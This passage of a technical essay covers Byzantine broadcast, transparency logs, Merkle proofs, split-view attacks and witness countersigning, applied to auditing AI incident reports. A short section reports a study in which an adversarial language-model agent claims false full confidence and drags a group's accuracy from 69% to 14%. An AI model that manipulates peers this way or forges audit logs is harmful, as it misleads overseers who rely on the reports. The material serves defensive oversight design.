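In the original example, each recipient hears from the source only through its own relay. If the first auditor is faulty, no protocol can guarantee that the regulator gets the report. Suppose an honest source issues "three failures" in one run and "no failures" in another, and the auditor blocks everything in both. The regulator receives nothing either time, so it must act the same way in both runs, and in at least one it fails to deliver what the source issued.

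Signatures prevent the auditor from forging other parties' messages, though it can still block them. Without signatures, it could invent echo and ready messages from every other party and make the regulator deliver any version it chose. If the regulator requires signed votes from *n* − *f* parties, the auditor can leave it without a report but cannot make it deliver a conflicting one, even if the source colludes. With all seven parties voting and *f* = 2, a version needs five votes, and any two groups of five share at least three members. At least one of those is honest and votes for only one version. If the regulator accepts the source's signature alone, however, a colluding source and auditor can deceive it.

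For a guarantee of delivery, the parties need independent routes, meaning routes that share no intermediary. Vaidya and Tseng (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication*, summarise the classical requirements using the connectivity *κ* of the network, which is the smallest number of parties whose removal cuts some of the others off from each other:

- without signatures, *κ* > 2*f*
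- with signatures, *κ* > *f*

Agreement requires enough independent routes for messages, in addition to the limits on *n*. Without signatures, a recipient must rely on the majority of the copies it receives. With 2*f* + 1 independent routes, *f* faulty parties can corrupt at most *f* copies, so the remaining *f* + 1 form a majority. With signatures, the recipient can discard any altered copy, so it needs only one honest route, and *f* + 1 independent routes always include at least one.

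The seven parties to report 17 have a connectivity of 1, because removing any single relay cuts off its recipient, so they cannot tolerate even one faulty party. If the regulator, the insurer and the hospital could all write to each other, connectivity would rise to 2, because no single removal would split the network. The network could then tolerate one faulty party if messages were signed, but not otherwise, because each relay would still have only two links. Routes also have to be independent. Two auditors under the same management may well fail together, in which case they count as one route.

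Longer routes also take more time. Lamport and colleagues show that their signed protocol needs *f* + *d* rounds to tolerate *f* faulty parties if any two honest parties can reach each other over at most *d* links without going through a faulty party. In the seven-party network with the extra links, *d* is at most 3 after one faulty party is removed, so agreement takes four rounds instead of two. If faulty relays split the honest parties into separate groups, each group can still agree internally, but the groups may not agree with each other.

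The connectivity requirements assume that messages can travel both ways along each link. Reports often travel only downwards, from source to auditor to regulator. Vaidya and Tseng find the exact condition for one-way links in the setting where each party starts with its own value and all must agree on one. Let reach*ᵤ*(*F*) be the set of parties, including *u*, that can get a message to *u* without using anyone in the group *F*. With signatures and a known limit on delays, agreement is possible if and only if

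|reach*ᵤ*(*F*) ∩ reach*ᵥ*(*F*)| ≥ *f* + 1

for every group *F* of at most *f* parties and every *u* and *v* outside it. Any two parties must therefore have at least *f* + 1 common parties that can get through to both. For report 17 with *f* = 1, take the first auditor as *F*. Only the regulator itself can reach the regulator, while the source, the deployer and the hospital can reach the hospital. The two sets have no member in common, and the condition requires two.

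Reliable broadcast does not require a direct link between every pair of parties. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks*, by Bonomi, Decouchant and colleagues, describes the usual method as combining Bracha's protocol with a second algorithm that carries messages between parties that have no direct link.

### What a recipient can infer from several sources

A recipient might not care whether everyone has the same text if it can find out what happened in the hospital. *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) studies how well one honest party can find out the truth when some of its informants lie. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether a prescription system fails more often than the law allows. Several parties, up to *f* of them faulty, each test the system *T* times and exchange signed messages in fixed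 rounds. The regulator must then answer yes or no.

For large *T*, the regulator's worst-case chance of error shrinks roughly as e^(−*ET*), where the exponent *E* depends on who can reach whom and on how informative each party's tests are. The regulator needs fewer tests when *E* is larger. To find the largest *E* that any protocol can achieve, Mallick and Chebolu compare two explanations of the same messages. Either the answer is no and the parties in a group *F*₀ are faulty, or the answer is yes and the parties in a group *F*₁ are faulty.

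They then draw what they call the pair graph. From the network they remove every party that is faulty under both explanations. They also remove every link between a party that is faulty only under the first explanation and one that is faulty only under the second. Such a link has a faulty party at one end whichever explanation is true, so the faulty parties can make it look the same in both cases. Let *S*(*F*₀, *F*₁) be the parties that are honest under both explanations and still connected to the regulator, including the regulator itself. The theorem is

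*E* = min *C*(*S*(*F*₀, *F*₁)), taken over all groups *F*₀ and *F*₁ of at most *f* parties,

where *C*(*S*) is the Chernoff information of the observations in *S*. This is the exponent that a reader would achieve if it received exactly those observations, all genuine. The regulator therefore does as well as if it had only the observations that survive the most confusing pair of explanations.

If every party can contact every other and up to *f* of them may be faulty, the regulator loses the evidence of up to 2*f* parties, because a different group of *f* can be faulty under each explanation. For example, suppose a regulator runs no tests itself and relies on six equally informative testers, one of which may lie. In the worst case, it does no better than a regulator with four testers known to be honest.

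On a sparser network, the loss also depends on which parties hold the most informative observations. One of Mallick and Chebolu's examples has six parties and one possible fault. The deciding party, *v*, forms a triangle with *a* and *b*, and a chain of three more parties, *c*, *d* and *e*, is attached to *a*. Three parties' observations are each worth 8 units of Chernoff information, and the other three parties' are each worth 1. If *b*, *c* and *d* hold the more informative observations, the exponent is 9. If *c*, *d* and *e* hold them, it drops to 2, since a faulty *a* can cut off all three. With direct links between all the parties, it would be 11 in both cases.

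The theorem assumes that the parties' observations are independent once the true answer is fixed, and the proof that no protocol can do better relies on this. Three auditors who each forward report 17 do not meet the assumption, because they share a single observation, which comes from the source. The result is more relevant to auditors who run their own tests, provided they don't all reuse the same test cases. Even then, two honest recipients may reach different answers, and Mallick and Chebolu leave open how well recipients could do if they had to agree.

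### Language-model agents that send conflicting messages

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these ideas to groups of language models that answer questions together. It counts two kinds of agent as Byzantine. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers, while adversarial agents may do anything, including sending inconsistent information to different neighbours. In classical work, a machine that follows the protocol but is mistaken about the world would count as honest.

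In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring ones that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours an agent may have. The network needs enough links that discarding *F* messages per agent does not split it into isolated groups. Lee and colleagues compare this method with CP-WBFT, an earlier one that relies on each agent's self-reported confidence. In one test, seven fully connected agents answered 30 commonsense questions, and one adversarial agent always claimed full confidence. Average accuracy stayed at 69.5% with the new method and fell from 69.0% to 14.3% with CP-WBFT.

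The adversary in this test gained influence through false confidence. The method never has two neighbours compare what a third agent sent them, so an agent that sends each a different but plausible answer could go unnoticed. Scoring also works best when agents can check answers by reasoning, which a regulator cannot do when one report says "no failures" and another says "three failures" at a hospital it has not visited.

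## Recording reports in an append-only log

The broadcast protocols work only if the recipients know who the others are and can exchange messages with them. A log removes that requirement, because each recipient deals with the log instead. The log's operator can add entries, but nobody can change or remove an existing entry without leaving evidence that others can detect. For report 17, the process would run like this:

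1. The source signs the report and registers it by sending it to the log's operator.
2. The operator checks the signature, adds the report to the log and returns a receipt, which is signed evidence that the log contains the report.
3. The source gives the report and the receipt to the auditors and the deployer, who pass on both.
4. Each recipient checks the source's signature on the report and the operator's signature on the receipt, and rejects any report without a valid receipt.

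The regulator and the hospital can both hold valid receipts for report 17 and still have different texts. This can happen if the log contains more than one report 17 or if the operator shows them different logs, and a receipt doesn't rule out either case.

Such logs are modeled on those for website certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check which public key belongs to which site. A company that issues certificates might give an impostor one for somebody else's site, and the site's owner might never find out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs in which owners can look for certificates they did not order. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) released it in December 2021 as an experimental protocol. Laurie and colleagues apply the protocol only to certificates but note that the same mechanism could log any kind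 of data.

A log also lets recipients find reports without depending on their relays. If the first auditor holds back a correction to report 17, the regulator can find it by searching the log. Checking the receipt for the original version would not reveal the correction, because that receipt stays valid.

### How three hashes prove that a report is in the log

An operator could prove that report 17 is in the log by handing over every entry, but this becomes impractical as the log grows. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Suppose the log has eight entries from several issuers, and report 17 is the sixth. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root hash, is left.

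```
                  root
             /            \
        h₁₂₃₄              h₅₆₇₈
        /    \             /    \
     h₁₂      h₃₄       h₅₆      h₇₈
     / \      / \       / \      / \
   h₁   h₂  h₃   h₄   h₅   h₆  h₇   h₈
```

In the notation used earlier, where ‖ means joining end to end,

h₆ = *H*(0 ‖ entry 6) and h₅₆ = *H*(1 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆).

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. Without them, someone could present the string h₅ ‖ h₆ as an entry, and it would lead to the correct root even though nobody had registered it.

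The operator signs the log's size together with the root hash, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. To show that report 17 is the sixth of eight entries, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The regulator then does four calculations:

1. It hashes its copy of the report to get h₆.
2. It combines h₅ and h₆ to get h₅₆.
3. It combines h₅₆ and h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈.
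4. It combines h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈ to get the root, which must match the root that the operator signed.

The regulator uses the entry's position to determine whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. If the auditor has changed "three failures" to "no failures", the regulator computes a different h₆ and therefore the wrong root.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) defines a standard format that combines the inclusion proof with the operator's signature on the root. It recommends leaving the root out of the receipt, so that the recipient's software has to compute it from the report before checking the signature. If the receipt included the root, badly written software might verify the signature without checking that the report leads to that root.

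### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof describes the log at one moment, so the regulator can't use it to check whether the operator has since rewritten older entries. To check that, the regulator keeps the last checkpoint it saw and asks for a consistency proof whenever it receives a newer one.

Go back to a time when the same log had only four entries and its root was h₁₂₃₄. When the log reaches seven entries, the operator pairs h₅ with h₆ as before. The seventh entry has no partner, so its hash moves up a level unchanged:

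h₅₆₇ = *H*(1 ‖ h₅₆ ‖ h₇)
root₇ = *H*(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇)

The regulator already has h₁₂₃₄ from the old checkpoint, so the consistency proof needs only one hash, h₅₆₇. The regulator combines the two and compares the result with the new signed root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not feasibly find a value of h₅₆₇ that combines with h₁₂₃₄ to produce the new root.

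One hash is enough here because the old root is also a node in the new tree, but some proofs need more. When a log grows from three entries to seven, as in an example from Laurie and colleagues, the proof takes four hashes: h₃, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. The regulator first rebuilds the old root from h₁₂ and h₃, which confirms that the operator supplied the right hashes for the old entries, and then uses all four hashes to build the new root.

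For a log with *n* entries, an inclusion proof has at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes and a consistency proof at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million entries, the limits are 20 hashes for inclusion, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and 21 for consistency. A log a thousand times larger would raise each limit by only ten hashes. Many proofs are shorter than these limits. Steele and colleagues give an example of a six-hash consistency proof for a log that grows from 20 entries to 104.

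Receipts reveal the log's size, because the recipient needs it to check the inclusion proof. Steele and colleagues warn that if a log held only notices of data breaches, each receipt would reveal how many breaches came before. A log for one company's incident reports would have the same problem, so a source that wants to keep the number of its reports private should use a log shared with other issuers.

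### Two versions of report 17 in an honest log

Suppose the log's operator follows every rule but the source does not. The source signs two conflicting reports, "no failures" and "three failures", marks both as report 17 version 1, and registers them as entries 6 and 7. The first auditor forwards "no failures" to the regulator with the receipt for entry 6, and the deployer forwards "three failures" to the hospital with the receipt for entry 7.

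Both receipts are valid because both texts are in the log. The regulator and the hospital could compare checkpoints and find that they match, since the log has only one history. They would discover the conflict only by comparing the reports or looking through the log's other entries.

In Laurie and colleagues' procedure, a monitor regularly fetches the log's latest checkpoint, verifies its signature, and downloads and inspects all the new entries. It also confirms that the entries produce the signed root, so the operator cannot leave one out of the download. To monitor reports, it would record each report's issuer, number, version and text hash. If an issuer's report 17 version 1 appears again with a different hash, the monitor has two conflicting texts signed by the source, which it can show to anyone.

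False reports are harder to recognise than false certificates. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one as soon as it appears. No recipient of report 17 knows how many failures there really were, so a monitor cannot recognise a false report that appears only once. Conflicting reports are easier to detect than false certificates, because a program can find them by searching for repeated identifiers, without knowing anything about hospitals. Somebody still has to run that program, and the regulator may already have acted on "no failures" by the time the program finds the conflict.

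The operator could prevent the conflict by accepting only one entry for each combination of issuer, number and version. The public ledger in Alimoğlu's design follows a rule of this kind. Under such a rule, the source would have no receipt for its second text, and a hospital that insists on receipts would reject that text. The source could still enter genuine corrections under a new version number.

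### How a dishonest operator shows a split view

Monitors and the one-entry rule depend on an honest operator. A dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log and show each recipient a different one. This is called a split view. Suppose the operator is colluding with the source, and the regulator and the hospital both hold the checkpoint for the log's first four entries.

1. The source signs two texts as report 17 version 1, one reading "no failures" and the other "three failures".
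2. The operator copies the log and continues it as two trees. The sixth entry is "no failures" in tree A and "three failures" in tree B. All the other entries are the same.
3. When both trees have eight entries, the operator signs a checkpoint for each. The checkpoints give the same size but different roots.
4. The operator issues a receipt from each tree. The first auditor passes "no failures" and the tree A receipt to the regulator, and the deployer passes "three failures" and the tree B receipt to the hospital.
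5. The regulator and the hospital each ask for a consistency proof from four entries to eight. The operator uses tree A to answer the regulator and tree B to answer the hospital.
6. The operator adds every later entry to both trees and keeps answering each recipient from the same tree as before.

The regulator's inclusion proof passes because "no failures" really is the sixth entry in tree A. Its consistency proof passes because tree A really does extend the first four entries. Using a superscript for the tree, the regulator calculates

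*H*(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈ᴬ) = rootᴬ,

and the hospital calculates

*H*(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈ᴮ) = rootᴮ.

Both equations are true. The regulator's calculation never uses the hospital's root, so the proofs cannot reveal that the roots differ.

A monitor can't detect the equivocation if the operator shows it only one of the trees. In tree A, the monitor finds a single report 17, and the entries it downloads produce the root the operator signed. The one-entry rule doesn't expose the equivocation either, because each tree contains only one report 17 version 1.

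The operator cannot forge the source's signature, so it needs the source's cooperation to show two texts. But it can hide a correction by itself. If the source honestly registers version 2, the operator can add it to tree B and leave it out of tree A, and a regulator who searches tree A will find only version 1.

The operator also has to keep the two groups apart permanently. No valid consistency proof can connect the regulator's checkpoint to a later checkpoint from tree B unless the operator finds two inputs with the same hash. If the regulator ever sees the hospital's checkpoint, it has two different roots that the operator signed for a log of eight entries, which proves that the operator misbehaved. Keeping the groups apart is harder when independent witnesses countersign checkpoints and when recipients compare the checkpoints they received.

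| | Source registers two versions | Operator shows a split view |
|---|---|---|
| Log's history | One tree with both versions | Two trees with one version each |
| Recipients' own checks | All pass | All pass |
| What a monitor finds | Both versions | Only the version in the tree it sees |
| Result of comparing checkpoints | They are consistent | They conflict |
| Proof of misbehaviour | Two texts signed by the source | Two checkpoints signed by the operator |

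Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view defeats their auditing methods. They conclude that clients must treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work. Who runs the log therefore matters for AI reports. If the company that operates the AI system also runs the log, showing a split view is hardly more difficult than signing two versions. If an outside operator runs it, the source needs an accomplice or a stolen key to show a split view.

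With certificate logs, websites reduce this risk by presenting evidence from several logs. If every recipient of report 17 required receipts from the same two independent logs, both operators would have to take part in a split view. Even if both logs were honest, the source could still register both versions in each, so recipients would also need monitors or a rule allowing only one entry per report.

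Equivocation would be harder to detect if recipients accepted a receipt from either of two logs. The source could register "no failures" in one log and "three failures" in the other, and neither log would contain a conflict. Recipients therefore have to agree on which logs they require, or have a monitor that reads all the logs they accept.

### The SCITT architecture

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the design of certificate logs to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published the architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. Toraman's draft on agent receipts builds on SCITT. The document focuses on software supply chains, but it lists audit reports among the statements an issuer might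 register, and the format would also work for report 17.

Each signed statement has a header, covered by the signature, that names the issuer and the subject. For report 17, the subject could be the report number and version. The log's operator registers the statement in five steps:

1. It authenticates whoever submits the statement.
2. It verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the header has the required fields.
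3. It applies the log's registration policy.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It issues a receipt, which recipients can check without contacting the log.

The operator must add the statement before releasing the receipt. Certificate logs instead return a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can remain in use for up to twice that time before anyone can audit it.

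Someone other than the issuer can submit a statement. If the hospital receives a signed report without a receipt, it could register the report itself, if the operator lets it submit entries. A monitor would then see the hospital's version even though the source had tried to keep it out of the log.

An issuer can log a confidential report by signing and registering a hash of it instead of the text. The issuer and subject remain readable in the header, so a monitor could find two different hashes for report 17 version 1 without reading either report.

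The registration policy could allow only one entry per identifier, because the operator may consider the log's current contents when it evaluates a statement. But Birkholz and colleagues leave any checks beyond the mandatory ones to the operator, who may choose to add none. The operator must register the policy in the log and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. If it adopted the one-entry rule and then accepted a second entry for report 17 version 1, an auditor with access to both entries could prove that the operator broke the rule.

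#### What SCITT means by equivocation

SCITT defines equivocation as a log operator giving recipients inconsistent proofs about which statement is at a given position in the log. Non-equivocation means that all the proofs come from one sequence of statements. A split view is therefore equivocation, but a source that registers two versions of report 17 in an honestly operated log is not equivocating under this definition.

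The architecture allows an issuer to make several statements about the same subject, and a later statement may supersede an earlier one. A recipient could therefore mistake the two versions of report 17 for an original and its update. Birkholz and colleagues warn that statements may not appear in the log in the order the issuer made them, so the order of the two versions doesn't establish whether one updates the other. The log needs a stricter rule about version numbers before a monitor can call the second text a violation.

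The security section uses the word more loosely. It says the architecture helps honest parties detect malicious actors who equivocate by sending signed statements to different entities, which sounds like what a dishonest source would do. The formal definition does not support the conclusion that a SCITT receipt rules out a second version of report 17, but someone who reads only this passage could easily draw it.

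#### A requirement without a mechanism

Birkholz and colleagues require the log to have no forks, and everyone with access must see the same entries in the same order. They mention trusted hardware and consensus protocols as ways to protect a log without prescribing either, and they leave the security of particular data structures to other documents. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a log could issue receipts in the standard format without offering the short check that it has only grown.

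The text's claim that any auditor who can read the log can easily identify an inconsistency holds for changes to the tree the auditor sees. In a split view, however, an auditor who sees tree A finds no inconsistency until somebody brings a receipt or checkpoint from tree B.

The security section covers other limits that matter for report 17. Registration proves that the issuer made a statement, but the statement may be false. An issuer can also leave some statements unregistered, so recipients should accept a statement only if they can find a receipt for it from a log they trust.

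If someone steals the key that signs receipts, the operator may roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. A log can therefore lose entries legitimately, and a dishonest operator could falsely report a theft to explain why the hospital's version has disappeared. Recipients should keep their old receipts and ask for evidence of any reported theft.

### AI audit trails that use logs

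AI audit trail designs from 2026 use logs differently, and not all of them protect against split views. Toraman's draft leaves that protection to whoever monitors the log.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model scores grant applications and trusted hardware signs each evaluation. The funding agency writes the signed evaluations to a log, and Bicakci recommends a Merkle tree with consistency proofs so that others can detect deletion or modification. The threat model includes an insider who changes scores after the model produces them and an agency that uses the wrong model, but not a log that shows different histories to different people.

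That omission affects the agency's list of approved models and scoring rules as well as the evaluations. Bicakci also puts this list in a transparency log, so that the agency cannot change the rules afterwards. With a split view, the agency and the log's operator could show an applicant one approved list and an appeals board another. Each list would have a valid signature and a valid place in the log.

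Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, deal with split views directly. Their system records each action of an AI agent in a hash chain and groups the records into batches, usually of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. If *Mₜ* is the root of batch *t*, the system calculates

*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*)

and publishes *Rₜ* on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone with a record and its proof can then compare the result with the published value.

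Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those at the final event, because no later event could reveal the change. With Merkle trees added, the system detected all edits and deletions. Neither method detected forks, in which the tester gave the log two different continuations, but the system detected every fork when it also published the Merkle roots on the blockchain.

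The design explains the increase from 0% to 100%. Each branch of a fork is valid by itself, and different branches produce different roots, so a verifier can tell them apart only by comparing their roots with a shared value. The blockchain provides that value, much like the shared channel that lets recipients agree despite more faulty parties. The result would also hold for report 17 if the regulator and the hospital checked the same blockchain entry.

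The recipients would first have to know which entry to check. The recorder publishes the blockchain address separately, for example in a signed document from the operator. An operator who gave the regulator and the hospital different addresses could publish a matching root for each, so the recipients need to get the address from the same place, as they do with the source's public key.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for monthly reports. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and projected that publishing 1,000 roots on the main Ethereum blockchain would cost $6,885, or about $7 each. On a separate network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, the same 1,000 roots would cost $2.30. They think an ordinary transparency log could be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree in advance on whom to trust. A regulator could arrange that agreement by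 naming the log in its rules.

Even if roots are published on a blockchain, the source can record two versions of report 17 in the same tree. The regulator and the hospital could each verify their own version against the published root without seeing the other. The Flight Recorder encrypts the full text and lets auditors open only selected records, so a monitor could search for the conflict only if the issuer, number and version were readable outside the encrypted part. The system also cannot detect an event that never reaches the recorder. If the operator emails the hospital a report without recording it, the published roots do not change, and the hospital will notice only if it asks for proof that the report was recorded.

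## Independent witnesses who countersign the log

A dishonest operator can maintain a split view as long as nobody sees both trees. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it accepted from a log and countersigns a new one only if it extends the last. If the regulator and the hospital both require countersignatures from enough of the same witnesses, the operator needs corrupt witnesses to maintain both trees.

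### What a witness checks before it signs

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure. It comes from C2SP, which publishes shared specifications for cryptographic software. Suppose the log from the earlier example had four entries and the root h₁₂₃₄ when a witness last countersigned it. The log now has eight entries, and report 17 is the sixth.

1. The operator sends the witness the old size (4), a consistency proof from four entries to eight, and the new signed checkpoint.
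2. The witness checks that it knows this log and that the log's key signed the checkpoint.
3. It compares the old size with the last size it countersigned. If the two differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
4. It uses the consistency proof to check that the new root extends the root it stored.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its countersignature, which includes the time of signing.

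If the operator submitted tree A, the witness has recorded a size of eight and rootᴬ. When the operator then submits tree B, which also has eight entries, the witness finds a different root for the same size and refuses to countersign. If the operator gives the old size as 4, the request fails at step 3. Waiting until tree B has nine entries also fails, because no valid consistency proof leads from rootᴬ to tree B. The witness may keep the rejected request, which could serve as proof of misbehaviour.

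The operator attaches the countersignatures to the checkpoint, and the source sends this bundle with the report. The regulator has a list of *w* witnesses and their public keys, and it accepts the report if at least *k* of them have signed the checkpoint. It can do this offline, without contacting the log, the witnesses or the hospital. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect people whose Internet connection an attacker controls. A regulator whose only contact is the first auditor is in much the same position. The auditor can still withhold the bundle, but it cannot forge countersignatures.

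Witnesses in this protocol receive only hashes, so they do not check the content of the entries. They would countersign a log in which report 17 is false, or an honest log that contains both "no failures" and "three failures" as report 17 version 1. A monitor would still have to find the conflict. Syta and colleagues wanted witnesses to do more where they could, such as checking that each version number of a piece of software has only one program file. The same check would work for report numbers, but a witness would need to read the entries. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the companion specification, allows for this by letting a witness attach further meaning to its signature, for instance that it has copied the whole log. A witness with a copy could promise not to sign any checkpoint of a log that has two texts under one identifier.

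### How many countersignatures are enough

An honest witness never signs two conflicting trees, but it can't detect whether the operator has shown other witnesses a different tree. In an early standards discussion, *Gossip draft CFA closed*, a participant raised this as an objection to relying on many signers.

Suppose *b* of the *w* witnesses are corrupt and sign anything. The operator shows tree A to *a* of the honest witnesses and tree B to the other *w* − *b* − *a*. With the corrupt witnesses signing both, tree A gets *a* + *b* countersignatures and tree B gets *w* − *a*. Both trees are acceptable to recipients if

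*a* + *b* ≥ *k* and *w* − *a* ≥ *k*.

Adding the two conditions gives *w* + *b* ≥ 2*k*. Whenever that holds, the operator can make the attack work by showing tree A to just enough honest witnesses to reach *k*. Recipients who all use the threshold *k* are therefore safe from a split view exactly when

2*k* > *w* + *b*.

A bare majority offers very little protection by this measure. On the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source project that develops transparency logs, Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring 8 of 15 witnesses. Niels Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could then publish split views without detection if monitors used the same rule. The attacker would show one tree to seven of the 14 honest witnesses and a different tree to the other seven. The corrupt witness would sign both, giving each tree eight countersignatures.

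If recipients require countersignatures from 10 of 15 witnesses, the scheme can tolerate four corrupt witnesses. Two conflicting trees need 20 countersignatures in total, but four corrupt witnesses signing both trees and 11 honest witnesses signing one each can supply only 19. If the honest witnesses split six and five, for example, one tree gets ten countersignatures and the other gets nine. With a fifth corrupt witness, the ten honest ones could split evenly and both trees would reach ten.

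According to Syta and colleagues, if at most *f* of 3*f* + 1 witnesses are faulty, recipients should require countersignatures from 2*f* + 1 of them. Any two groups of that size share an honest member, which is also why the broadcast protocols use this threshold.

### What a high threshold costs

The operator can't issue an acceptable checkpoint until *k* witnesses have signed, so no more than *w* − *k* can be offline. For 15 witnesses:

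| Countersignatures required | Corrupt witnesses tolerated | Unavailable witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 14 | 0 |

Corrupt witnesses can also refuse to sign. For the log to keep working when *f* witnesses refuse, *k* can be at most *w* − *f*. Together with 2*k* > *w* + *f*, this gives *w* > 3*f*. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10 or 11, the log can therefore tolerate up to four corrupt witnesses, whether they sign both trees or sign nothing.

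A witness outage delays new reports, but old ones can still be checked. Normally the wait is short. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a log for encryption keys whose software asks all the witnesses at once and publishes as soon as enough have replied, which adds less than a second. A monthly incident report could wait days for a witness to come back online.

An urgent report might need a fallback for when witnesses can't be reached. Syta and colleagues suggest that a device could normally require countersignatures from half the witnesses but accept an update with few or none if its owner installs it by hand. A hospital could likewise accept an urgent report provisionally. It would have to treat that copy as unwitnessed until the countersignatures arrive, because a dishonest operator could fake an outage to bypass the witnesses.

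### When monitors require more than recipients do

Dahlberg answered the objection to 8 of 15 by saying that the rule was meant for recipients and that monitors should behave differently. If recipients require *k*ᵣ countersignatures and monitors require *k*ₘ, the same addition shows that the operator can't give a recipient one tree and a monitor another as long as

*k*ᵣ + *k*ₘ > *w* + *b*.

If monitors required 12 of 15 countersignatures, the rule of 8 would therefore withstand four corrupt witnesses. With one corrupt witness, the operator can still give the regulator and the hospital different trees with eight countersignatures each, but neither tree can then collect 12. The monitor receives no tree it can accept and has to treat that as an alarm, which gives the recipients a warning.

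Valsorda gives an example in which recipients require countersignatures from 3 of 10 witness operators, and notes that monitors would then need at least 8. Because 3 and 8 add up to 11, the two groups of signers must share at least one operator, which is enough only if all ten are honest. With one corrupt operator, monitors would need nine countersignatures, and with two they would need all ten. Three corrupt operators could satisfy the recipients by themselves, so no threshold for monitors would help.

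Monitors also need a source for the extra countersignatures, because an operator that stops collecting once recipients are satisfied has none to give them. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves this problem unsolved. Some logs could collect more in the background, but others might not be able to, and their monitors might have to contact the witnesses directly.

### Old checkpoints and lost records

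An operator can also deceive a monitor with a genuine but outdated checkpoint. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes an attack in which the witnesses countersign a series of checkpoints, but the operator shows the monitor only the first few. The operator then adds a malicious entry. A recipient accepts the entry because the newest checkpoint covers it and has all its countersignatures, while the monitor finds it late or never. There is only one tree, so nobody can later prove that the log or a witness broke a rule.

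With report 17, the monitor could be stuck on an earlier state of the log that contains "no failures" but not yet the conflicting "three failures". A regulator looking for corrections could likewise be stuck on a state from before version 2.

The time in each countersignature lets a monitor detect when the operator is showing it an old version of the log. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a countersignature means that the checkpoint was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at that time. A monitor can reject countersignatures that are too old, and an honest witness will not renew a checkpoint of four entries after signing one of eight. To keep showing the monitor the old version, the operator would have to hide the larger one from enough witnesses to meet the monitor's threshold, and the rule for the two thresholds then applies again. In Valsorda's log,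 checking the age of countersignatures took about 15 lines of code. That log republishes its checkpoint once a day even when nothing has changed, so a monitor knows roughly how old the newest one can be.

A witness that loses its records is as dangerous as a corrupt one. Without a stored checkpoint, it treats the log as new, and the protocol then requires no consistency proof. Restoring an old backup can be just as dangerous. A witness that signed tree A at eight entries and then restored a backup from four entries would also sign tree B. Both cases count towards *b*, even though nobody has been dishonest.

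Two requests that arrive together can also make the witness's record go backwards, if the witness checks a smaller checkpoint, accepts a larger one, and then saves the smaller. The specification therefore requires the witness to check and save in one indivisible step.

Möller argues that a recipient who sees a single countersignature must assume it is the witness's first. The countersignature therefore reveals little about the log's past. It is useful because the witness has now seen the entry and will notice a later attempt to erase it, but only if the witness keeps its records.

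### Witnesses with the same owner

The formula treats *b* as a number of separate failures, but one failure can corrupt several witnesses. The 15 witnesses in the Sigsum discussion were ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated machines that custodians keep in different places. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* attributes all of them to Google's TrustFabric team. Möller thought their software updates were probably the easiest target, and that an attack there could take over all 15 as easily as one. On that assumption, *b* is either 0 or 15, and requiring 10 of 15 witnesses is hardly safer than requiring 8. For this reason, Möller accepted the majority rule as a starting point.

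Sigsum's first built-in policy for production use has a similar weakness. According to *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026), it relies on three witnesses run by three companies with the same parent company. Two of these companies also run the two logs.

Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs his log and is also one of its three witnesses, alongside Google's team and the VPN company Mullvad. Recipients require countersignatures from any two of the three. Geomys's published server configuration puts the log and the Geomys witness on the same machine. If Geomys were dishonest, it could show one tree to Google and another to Mullvad and countersign both, because 2 × 2 is not greater than 3 + 1. Dropping the Geomys witness and requiring both of the others would be safer, though either of them could then halt the log by going offline. Little depends on this log, which is a demonstration registered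 for testing, but a two-of-three rule in a contract would also look reassuring and would have the same weakness if the operator were one of the witnesses.

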